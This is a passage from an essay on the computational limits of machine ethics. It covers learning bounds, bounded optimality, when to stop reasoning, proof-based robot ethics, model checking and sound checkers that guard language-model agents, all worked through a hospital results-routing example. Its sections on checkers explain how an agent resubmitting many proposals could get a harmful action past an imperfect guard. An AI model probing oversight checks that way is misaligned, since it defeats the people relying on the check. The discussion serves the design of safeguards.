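Virtue ethics is about good character, which people acquire through experience. Stenseke considers only the learning. If a learner chooses from a finite set of |H| candidate rules, then

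n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough to make it wrong in at most a fraction ε of future cases, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a million candidate rules, an error rate of 1 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, that is about 1,700 examples. The formula assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right, that the learner finds a rule that fits all the examples, and that future cases come from the same source. A privacy officer could label 1,700 calls, but they would not include a trick that an insurer invents next year. Finding a rule that fits can also be intractable, even with plenty of examples.

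Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, assuming that P is not equal to NP and that no physical machine is vastly faster than an ordinary computer. (The article prints "false" for the second assumption, but the argument needs "true".) Like the halting-problem arguments, this rules out a guarantee for every possible case but has little bearing on an agent with a dozen possible actions. Stenseke accepts that intractable problems can be harmless when they are small. He rejects the common view that following rules always takes less computation than weighing outcomes, because someone first has to work out good rules.

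### What a stored rule saves

In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), Stenseke and the cognitive scientist Christian Balkenius had already measured the running times of three programs in a simulated world of ten situations. Each situation offered several actions, and each action had a consequence worth a random whole number between −40 and +40. A program could learn this value only by trying the action.

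- The explorer tried every action once. After that, it compared all the saved values each time and chose the highest.
- The satisficer repeated any action that it already knew to have a positive value.
- The hybrid explored in the same way as the explorer, then saved the best action as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y".

Over 300 decisions, all three stabilized after about 100. The explorer and the hybrid both reached the best available values, but the hybrid used only a twentieth of the resources, counting each machine operation as one unit. The satisficer was much faster than the explorer but reached worse outcomes.

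Stenseke and Balkenius present this as a comparison of deontology and consequentialism, but none of the programs started with moral rules. They measured how much a program saves by remembering an answer instead of working it out again, which a thorough consequentialist would also do. The saved rules stayed correct because the simulated world never changed. A program that explores has to perform bad actions as well as good ones, so the hospital could let its agent explore only in a simulation.

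### Judging the program instead of the conclusion

It makes little sense to fault an agent for sometimes missing the best action if no program could always find it in time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard. An agent should run the program l that has the highest expected value, V(l, M, E), of all the programs its machine M could run in its environment E. They called such an agent bounded optimal.

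Bounded optimality applies to a program's overall performance. A bounded-optimal agent may get a particular case wrong because any program that got it right would be too slow in other cases.

Russell and Subramanian claimed that designers can build such programs and prove them optimal, and they did this for some simple designs. One of their examples was a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. They also suggested defining AI as the study of bounded optimality, but said this "may, or may not, stand the test of time". A slightly different machine may have a different best program, so they also defined a weaker version of optimality. In this version, the program only has to match the best one on hard enough problems, and it may run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

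A hospital can't compare its agent with every possible program, but it can run several programs on the same computer with the same calls. It has to define good performance, and an average could mislead it. A program might get the best average by giving up on very long files, which often belong to the sickest patients. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Jon Doyle (1992) gives the example of bicycles built for a rider of average size, which are no good to a population of tall adults and short children. The hospital should therefore set a minimum standard for each group of patients as well as for the average.

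### When to stop reasoning

Logic alone gives an agent no reason to stop drawing conclusions. Doyle sums up the logical rule for drawing them as "If it's sound, do it!" and points out that the value of a conclusion also depends on how the agent will use it and when it arrives.

In the late 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy gave the name "anytime algorithm" to a procedure that has a usable answer whenever it is interrupted, and whose answers tend to improve with time. A route planner can work this way by starting with any passable route and then looking for shorter ones. An ordinary proof search can't, because an incomplete proof doesn't establish its conclusion. But an agent with belief levels can finish level 0, then level 1, and so on, and if interrupted, it keeps every sound conclusion from the levels it has completed. The agent also needs an action ready at all times, such as holding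 the result until morning, and should replace that action when it finds a better one.

Some algorithms have to know their time limit in advance. Designers can make these interruptible too, by running them with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, and keeping the latest answer. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. For example, if the agent is interrupted just before the 8-second run ends, it has used almost 15 seconds and has the answer from the 4-second run. Once the first run has finished, the agent always has an answer at least as good as one run lasting a quarter of the total time would have given it.

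The agent should go on reasoning only while the expected improvement in its decision is greater than the cost of delay. If U(a) is the expected value of action a now, and U′(a) is its expected value after more reasoning, the condition is

E[max U′(a)] − max U(a) > cost of delay

where E stands for the average over what the reasoning might reveal. Reasoning that can't change the action is worth nothing by this measure, even if it proves something interesting.

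Suppose the hospital agent is 95 per cent sure that Dr Adams is treating Ms Berg. It could send him the result now, hold it until morning, or spend ten minutes reading the handover notes and rotas, which would settle who her doctor is. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that a result sent to the wrong doctor helps nobody.

| | Routine cholesterol result | Dangerous potassium result |
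|---|---|---|
| The right doctor gets it now | +10 | +1,000 |
| The wrong doctor gets it | −200 | −200 |
| The agent holds it until morning | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of ten minutes' delay | 1 | 100 |
| Expected value of sending it now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5 | 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 200 = 940 |
| Best action without more reasoning | Hold it (0) | Send it (940) |
| Value once the doctor is known, before the cost of delay | 10 | 1,000 |
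| Gain from more reasoning | 10 | 60 |
| What the agent should do | Reason for ten more minutes | Stop and send it |

The agent is equally unsure in both cases, but it should stop early only with the potassium result. With that result, it should keep reasoning only if its doubt about Dr Adams is above about 8 per cent. The hospital may not trust the exact values, but it can check whether changing them changes the decision.

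An agent that considers only one step at a time can stop too soon. Suppose it is 85 per cent sure which doctor should receive the cholesterol result, and neither the rota nor the handover notes alone could make it more than 95 per cent sure. Sending the result is worthwhile only above 95.2 per cent, so neither check can change the decision by itself, and the agent would skip both. Doing both would settle the question and gain 10 units. The agent therefore has to consider sequences of checks, which also takes time.

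The designers have to limit this reasoning about reasoning. Doyle notes that a choice can be rational even if the agent never calculated that it was, as when a traveller copies a better-informed companion. The designers can measure in advance how often extra time improves the agent's decisions, then set fixed limits, perhaps twenty seconds for a dangerous result and ten minutes for a routine one. They should measure delay by its harm to the patient, because counting only computing time will give the wrong limits.

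### What to do without a proof

When time runs out, the agent may not have proved whether Dr Adams is treating Ms Berg. It could refuse to act, ask a person, take a step it can correct later, or follow a simple rule. With the same invented numbers, suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to find the right doctor. The agent could also ring the ward and ask whoever is treating Ms Berg to log in and open her file. That takes two minutes, and interrupting the ward counts as a loss of 5 units.

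| Fallback | Routine result | Dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and hold the result until morning | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the clerk | 10 − 2 = 8 | 1,000 − 200 = 800 |
| Ring the ward | 10 − 0.2 − 5 = 4.8 | 1,000 − 20 − 5 = 975 |
| Follow the rule "send it to the last known doctor" | −0.5 | 940 |

Refusing is the worst choice for the dangerous result. The agent also has a duty to inform Ms Berg's doctor, and Ms Berg could die before morning, though refusing can look safe because it discloses nothing. Refusing is reasonable only when waiting does little harm and somebody will deal with the matter soon. Even then, the agent should report that it has given up, since otherwise nobody knows there is anything to deal with.

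Asking a person is best for the routine result, but the clerk may be at home at three in the morning. So each question needs a deadline and an action the agent will take if no answer comes. And if the agent asks about every fifth result, the clerk may start to approve its suggestions without reading them.

Ringing the ward works well for the dangerous result because the harmful mistake can still be corrected. The agent can't take back the call, but the call reveals only that an urgent result is waiting, and reading it requires passing the login check. Calling scores higher than reasoning for ten more minutes and then messaging the right doctor, which would score 900. A designer may therefore do more good by giving the agent a better fallback than a faster prover.

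If someone can delay the agent, it must not become more permissive when it runs out of time. If it released results whenever it couldn't finish checking a caller, an insurer's employee could get them by sending a forty-page letter and waiting for the time to run out. The agent should first rule out anything the hospital absolutely forbids, then compare the values of the remaining options.

### The case for simple moral rules

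The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people rarely weigh all the consequences when they act morally, and that they often do better with a simple rule. One of his reasons is that finding the best action is usually impossible, because the calculation is intractable or nobody knows all the consequences. He also argues that ignoring information can make a decision more accurate. Someone who estimates the importance of many factors from a few past cases will partly fit chance features of those cases, and a rule with nothing to estimate avoids this error.

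In 2009, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 models for choosing investments with the rule of dividing the money equally among the options. None of the models consistently did better than this rule. Parents often use the same rule to divide their time among their children.

Stenseke reports a result that also supports the view that more reasoning can make things worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, perfect reasoners betray each other from the start. Betrayal is the best choice in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that players with too little memory to count the rounds can keep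 cooperating.

But simple rules can also lead to terrible acts, as one of Gigerenzer's own examples shows. In 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland ordered his men to massacre Jewish villagers, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward at first. Gigerenzer explains this partly by the rule "don't break ranks", which helps people cooperate in other settings. He suggests far fewer would have taken part if the commander had asked those willing to kill to step forward.

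Gigerenzer can reply that he never claimed a rule is good everywhere, only that it may suit a particular environment. But checking whether it does requires a standard for good results that doesn't come from the rule. Stenseke uses the term "optimistic conservatism" for trusting a rule because it has worked so far, without comparing it with alternatives. Before the agent goes into service, the hospital could test the rule "if the laboratory marks a result as critical, ring the ward first" on past cases, and keep it if it does about as well as the full calculation. The hospital would have to test the rule again if the laboratory started marking every fifth result as critical, because the ward might stop answering.

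### Considering more people or looking further ahead

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, make a bolder claim, that the major ethical theories are themselves strategies for reasoning with limited resources. They represent a moral problem as a network of individuals and the links through which they affect one another. An agent may treat several individuals as one group to save effort. Its breadth, b, is the number of individuals or groups plus the number of links it considers, and its depth, H, is the number of time steps it looks ahead. With a budget B, it has to satisfy

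αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 1,000, an agent with a breadth of 100 can look 9 steps ahead. Doubling the breadth to 200 reduces this to 4.

Their worked example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two pairs. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads especially widely from the connector. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

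| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks only two steps ahead also sanctions the connector, which is about 0.32 worse in the long run. Too little breadth can do the same damage, because a moderator that treats the extremists and the connector as one group can't sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead it looks.

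Kanwal and colleagues then assign each ethical theory a place in this scheme. Act utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, involves considering many individuals at moderate depth. Contractualism, which is based on whether anyone could reasonably object, involves considering a few in great depth. Virtue ethics involves relying on learned habits without looking ahead. They call these descriptions caricatures, and say each strategy is efficient in its own kind of situation.

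The example doesn't support this claim, because it compares depths and groupings under a single measure of welfare and never compares two theories. Kanwal and colleagues also don't prove that contractualism, say, gives the best results for the computation it uses when few people are involved. They assume a formula for the amount of computation, and the trade-off follows directly from it. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare plans, which can be the largest part, as Stenseke's count of combinations shows. And when an agent groups individuals, the model still lets it predict outcomes from the full network but counts only the computation for the simplified one.

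A more basic problem is that the model scores every theory by a discounted sum of welfare, so it treats the other theories as approximations to something close to utilitarianism. Suppose one option gives two people 5 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 9 and the other 2. A utilitarian chooses the second, which has the higher total. A contractualist, as Kanwal and colleagues model the theory, chooses the first, because its worst-off person gets 5 rather than 2. They would still disagree if they had unlimited computing power. Kanwal and colleagues accept that people can also disagree about what matters, but if so, limited resources explain only part of the difference between the theories.

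The point about grouping holds whichever theory is right. If the hospital agent's designers save effort by putting all outside callers into one category, the agent has to treat Ms Berg's family doctor and her insurer alike. More time to reason won't help, because the agent has no way to represent the difference.

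## Checking the agent's actions with a logic outside it

However well the hospital designs its agent's internal logic, the agent will sometimes act on a bad guess because it ran out of time or a language model misread a note. An outside check can stop some of these actions before they do harm. The strictest version lets a robot take an action only if a person or program has proved that the action is permitted.

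### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, wanted robots to perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". Their main argument is that proof is a better basis for trust than testing. A robot in intensive care can kill someone, and a machine that has passed every trial may still fail the next one, whereas a proof leaves no gap between the evidence and the conclusion. The method also produces a record that people can read, and it lets them set the robot's ethics in advance, using whichever moral theory they prefer.

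The method has five steps:

1. People choose an ethical code and write it in English. They may mix theories, for example by weighing costs and benefits for doses of painkillers but applying strict rules to mercy killing.
2. Logicians translate the code into formulas of a deontic logic.
3. They add general truths about time and action, and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan.
4. Programmers implement the logic's axioms and rules of inference, so that a theorem prover can search for proofs.
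5. If the prover can't settle whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends what it is doing and consults human overseers, who have their own software for examining the question.

Their example has two robots working overnight in intensive care. The first looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to provide organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. The best outcome is that the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug. Bringsjord and his co-authors asked a prover whether this outcome follows from each of four candidate codes:

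| Code | Life support | Pain drug | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | The first robot ought to end it | No rule | No |
| O | No rule | The second robot ought not to delay it | No |
| J* | The first robot ought to end it | The second robot ought to delay it | No |
| O* | The first robot ought not to end it | The second robot ought not to delay it | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. The code gives each robot its duty, the robots do what they ought to do, and so both patients get what they need. None of code O's rules is wrong, but the code fails because it has no rule about life support.

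In the middle step of that proof, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet their duties. The example therefore shows that obeying O* leads to the best outcome, but not that a given robot's software obeys it. It is still useful to know where O* leads before a robot goes into service. The hospital could use the same method to check whether its data agent's rules ever permit sending a result to an insurer.

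### What refusals cost

If each action must be proved permissible before the robot takes it, the prover must be sound, since an unsound one could "prove" that the robot may switch off life support. The prover doesn't have to be complete, because if it misses the proof that an action is permissible, the robot only withholds that action. A prover that gives up after two seconds would be enough, and so would an agent limited to belief level 1.

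However, Bringsjord and his co-authors also wanted robots to perform every relevant obligatory action, apart from ties and conflicts. Missed proofs matter a great deal here, because a hospital agent that never derives its duty to inform Dr Adams sends nothing, and a checker that only examines proposed actions can't catch the omission. So the agent needs enough logic to find its duties, and the hospital's list of five inferences was meant to provide it. The hospital can also run a separate program that looks for omissions, such as any result that has had no recipient for twenty minutes.

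Withholding an action can also do harm. In the intensive-care example, the code must prevent two acts, one of which is delaying the drug. The second robot does exactly that if it can't prove that it may give the drug and stops to consult someone. Waiting is also an action, and a robot that needed a proof before it could wait would have no way to respond to a failed proof. The designers therefore have to approve a fallback beforehand.

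Refusals also use up people's time. Suppose the hospital agent handles 200 results a day and refuses to send 5 per cent of them because it can't prove that it may. If a clerk needs 20 minutes for each of these ten results, the clerk spends more than three hours a day on them.

Bringsjord and his co-authors expected provers to be fast enough, because a code and its supporting facts would probably total no more than four million formulas. But the number of formulas doesn't reliably indicate how hard a problem is, and the example of twenty patients and nineteen beds was difficult with only 380 simple statements. Bringsjord and his co-authors also conceded that robots will work with people who neglect their duties, and that standard deontic logic can derive a contradiction from such a situation.

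### Verifying the program before it runs

The alternative is for designers to prove something about the agent's program once, before it goes into service. The agent itself then needs no theorem prover. The usual technique is model checking, which works as follows:

1. The designers write the property they want in a temporal logic, in which □p means that p is true now and at every later moment.
2. The model checker starts the program and follows every course it could take, including every way the surroundings might respond.
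3. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it reports the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds.

The search always ends if the program and its surroundings have finitely many states, though there may be too many to search in practice. Most model checkers examine a simplified description of a program, but Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues use one that runs the actual code of a BDI agent on a modified Java virtual machine. This machine can go back to any choice and try the other branch.

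Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied it to an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. Another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder matches the turn and keeps coming. The agent has no stored plan left, so it asks a planner for new ones. The planner marks each with the principles it risks violating, which the designers have ranked from 1 for the least serious to 4 for the most:

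| Plan | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn right to avoid a collision (2) |
| Make an emergency landing | Stay above 500 feet (2); don't hit objects on the ground (3); don't hit aircraft (4) |
| Return to base | Don't hit aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. When the intruder follows again, it returns to base, because an emergency landing carries the same worst risk and two others besides. One of the properties that the researchers checked was

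□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

where B means "the agent believes" and φ₄ is the principle about hitting aircraft. In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, it believes that every plan it hasn't tried does too. There was a similar property for each of the other three principles. The intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so the model checker covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds for each property on an ordinary desktop computer. This was a very small problem with plans that the researchers had written by hand, and Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would scale.

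Both halves of the property concern what the agent believes. If the planner forgot to mark the return to base as risky, the agent could choose it first and the property would still hold. In the abstract of the team's later journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), the agent likewise provably chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The restriction to beliefs is deliberate. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) recommends verifying the agent's choices, which are finite, instead of their effects in the world, which are typically infinite.

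The difference between a robot's choices and their effects can be large. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a small robot that could stop people, played by other small robots, from walking into a hole by getting in their way. When two people were in danger, it saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the scene as a grid of 25 squares so that a model checker could cover it. They verified that the first person never falls in if the robot believes that this person is in danger and that it has a clear path. They could not verify that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person.

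In the grid, the first person never falls in. But the robot in the grid can reach any square in a single move, while the physical robot sometimes did not have time to reach both people. The proof covers only the grid, so the same result shouldn't be expected of the physical robot.

### What the two camps agree on

Bringsjord and Dennis later wrote *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* with Vivek Nallur and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu. The paper first sets out their separate views. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu still want every action to be the conclusion of a formal proof or argument. They would now build the ethical reasoning into the operating system, so that none of the agent's code can avoid it. Checking such a proof takes little more than matching each step against a permitted form of inference.

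Dennis replies that correct reasoning can start from badly engineered premises. Her example uses the doctrine of double effect, which forbids an action if the agent intends any of its harmful consequences, even when the overall result is good. A smart home should turn on the lights when a family has to escape at night. But if its designers have classified using electricity as a harm and every effect of an action as intended, the doctrine forbids turning on the lights. This reasoning would pass a proof checker. Dennis therefore wants validation even for systems that reason by proof, and she would let the method depend on the job. Some systems need proof behind every decision, others need only a governor that filters the actions of an otherwise opaque program, and in some cases a learned component may be enough.

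Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reject ethics based on machine learning alone, because they think ethical principles have to be stated and then applied to circumstances that no past data contain. They also offer a theorem that artificial moral agents already exist. Dennis and Nallur accept that the theorem follows from its definitions but doubt that those definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. A hospital should require the same things whichever side is right.

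The agreements are more useful. All four authors think that a form of ethical reasoning good enough for many applications can be formalised, and that most current systems whose decisions have ethical consequences should use one. They also think that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring after deployment are essential at present, because it is often hard to tell when a principle applies. In 2006 Bringsjord contrasted proof with trials and called trials unreliable, but here he accepts that an agent that reasons by proof needs trials as well.

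### Unsound proposer, sound checker

Both camps' methods allow one part of the agent to propose an action and another to justify it. A designer can divide the work between a proposer, which suggests conclusions or actions by any means, and a checker, which accepts only what it can verify. If the checker is sound, the pair is sound, no matter how unreliable the proposer is. The pair can still miss a right answer, either because the proposer never suggests it or because the checker rejects it.

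The clearest success is in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof is explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. This checking is routine, even for a proof that may have taken years to find. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was ready on 18 October and its Lean version the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October. Language models make elementary errors in long proofs, as the section on unsound inference described, but this is no reason to doubt a proof that Lean has accepted, because Lean would have rejected a faulty step.

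Lean can accept a proof without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to work through them.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. The same release included a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long satisfiability problems must take to solve. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, so disproving it doesn't show that P equals NP. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that even a machine-checked proof needs people to examine its formal statement. If the definition of running time were mistaken, for example, Lean could accept a valid proof of something nobody had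 asked about.

People can also easily assume that a checker verified more than it did. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem, about one such space, while the accompanying papers also claim there are infinitely many.

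In mathematics this problem is manageable because the statements are short compared with the proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a release that lists its twelve main formal statements, so anyone checking the translation can read those instead of 249 pages.

### Checkers for actions

Several research groups have tried the same division for agents that act. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture with three parts. A moral module applies ranked, defeasible rules to the situation and lists the permitted types of action. A decision-making module, which may be a language model, picks a specific action that serves its goal. A guard then blocks the action unless it belongs to a permitted type. A human adviser can correct the rules, much as the judge corrected Dargasz's robot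 on the bridge.

In one example, a patient writes to an AI therapist that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The only rule that applies protects private information, including the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule that takes priority over privacy. Later the guard might stop the therapist from reporting the risk to a telephone number that isn't an emergency number.

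In another version, the patient asks the therapist not to intervene. One rule now supports reporting the danger, another supports respecting the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked them. The moral module permits both actions, and the decision-making module chooses between them. The guard would therefore approve staying silent while the patient goes to the park. It would be working as designed, but the most important choice in the case would be left to the part of the system that offers no guarantee. A person should decide when an agent's rules leave such a serious conflict unresolved.

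Jahn and colleagues have small working implementations and plan to measure how reliable the full architecture is and how much it slows an agent down. Such measurements already exist for AgentSpec, a simpler system that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025. AgentSpec is a language for writing rules that a program enforces while a language-model agent runs. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to test and what to do if they hold, such as blocking the action or asking the user.

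In its developers' tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe runs by agents that execute code and all hazardous actions in a set of simulated robot tasks, while adding only milliseconds of delay. Those rules were written for known hazards. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robot tasks instead, they caught about 71 per cent of the hazards, and a checker that applied them perfectly would still miss the rest.

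### Why approving an action proves less

A mathematician checking a Lean proof can compare one fixed statement with one well-understood question, but the hospital's rules have to cover every possible caller. Code O had no rule about life support, the AI therapist had none about foreseeable harm, and the hospital at first had none about paramedics. The designers can choose whether a missing rule leads to a refusal or a disclosure, but they can't use a sound checker to find out which rules are missing.

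Rules can also contain errors that are easy to overlook. In another case from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or go straight on into a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as most serious, at 4, and damaging the unmanned aircraft as least serious, at 1. The program printed beside it has the four ranks in reverse order. That program would send the unmanned aircraft into the manned one under the paper's method of comparing plans.

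The prototype turned left, so the error is probably only in the printed listing. A model checker would catch such an error in a real program if somebody wrote the property from the intended ranking, but not if they copied the ranking from the program. At the hospital, the privacy officer should therefore write the properties without looking at the agent's code.

Getting the facts right is harder. A theorem in Lean rests on a few axioms that hardly ever change, while each decision about a result needs new premises about who is calling and who is on duty. If a language model wrongly extracts from a handover note that Dr Chen has taken over from Dr Adams, the checker can validly prove from that false premise that the agent may send the result to Dr Chen. So the checker, like the agent, should get its facts from the rota and the staff list wherever it can.

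Repeated attempts are dangerous when a checker has gaps, though they are harmless in mathematics, where a false proof fails however often a model resubmits it. If the checker wrongly passes one harmful proposal in a hundred, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries a hundred different harmful proposals has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. This can happen without the agent intending harm, if it keeps looking for an action that the checker accepts. The hospital should stop the agent after a few rejections and have someone look at what it was trying to do.

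### Rice's theorem

No program can inspect every agent's code and correctly report whether the agent will ever misbehave. This follows from a proof Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The proof covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

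The proof works like the argument about the engineer's railway switch. For any program B and input y, a programmer can write a program that runs B on y and sends Ms Berg's result to her insurer only if B stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program ever sends the result would therefore solve the halting problem. For any other property, the programmer takes a program that loops for ever and a second program that differs from it in that property, and writes a program that behaves like the first if B never stops and like the second if B stops.

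Rice's theorem limits checkers less than it may seem to:

- It doesn't prevent a checker from judging one proposed message. "Send this result to Dr Chen" is a single action, and comparing it with a list of rules always ends.
- It does apply when the proposed action is to run a program, as when a coding agent wants to execute a script. No checker can approve all the harmless scripts and reject all the harmful ones. Like the guard at the railway, it can insist on a proof of safety, or the designers can run scripts where they have no access to patients' results.
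- It doesn't apply to programs that have finitely many states, like the aircraft's agent in its simulated surroundings.

Practical limits matter more for an agent that contains a language model. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) judges that fully formal verification is probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because some of their components aren't symbolic. But the hospital doesn't have to verify the language model. Its designers can have the model checker assume that the language model may propose anything at any moment, just as the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment. They can then try to prove that the surrounding program never sends a message that hasn't passed the logical check. This combines Dennis's method with Bringsjord's, because the designers verify once that no action can avoid the check, and the check is then applied to every action.

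Suppose the checker approves the proposal to send Ms Berg's result to Dr Chen. How much the hospital can conclude depends on the question:

| Question | Does the approval answer it? | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does permission follow from the formal rules and the recorded facts? | Yes, if the checker is sound | Nothing |
| Is Dr Chen really treating Ms Berg? | No | A current rota, or a login check on the ward |
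| Do the formal rules match what the hospital means? | No | A privacy officer who reads them and tries difficult cases |
| Did the agent send exactly the approved message? | No | A design in which only the checker can release messages |
| Has the agent overlooked another duty? | No | A separate search for results that nobody has received |
| Was this the best thing to do? | No | A comparison with the other permitted actions |
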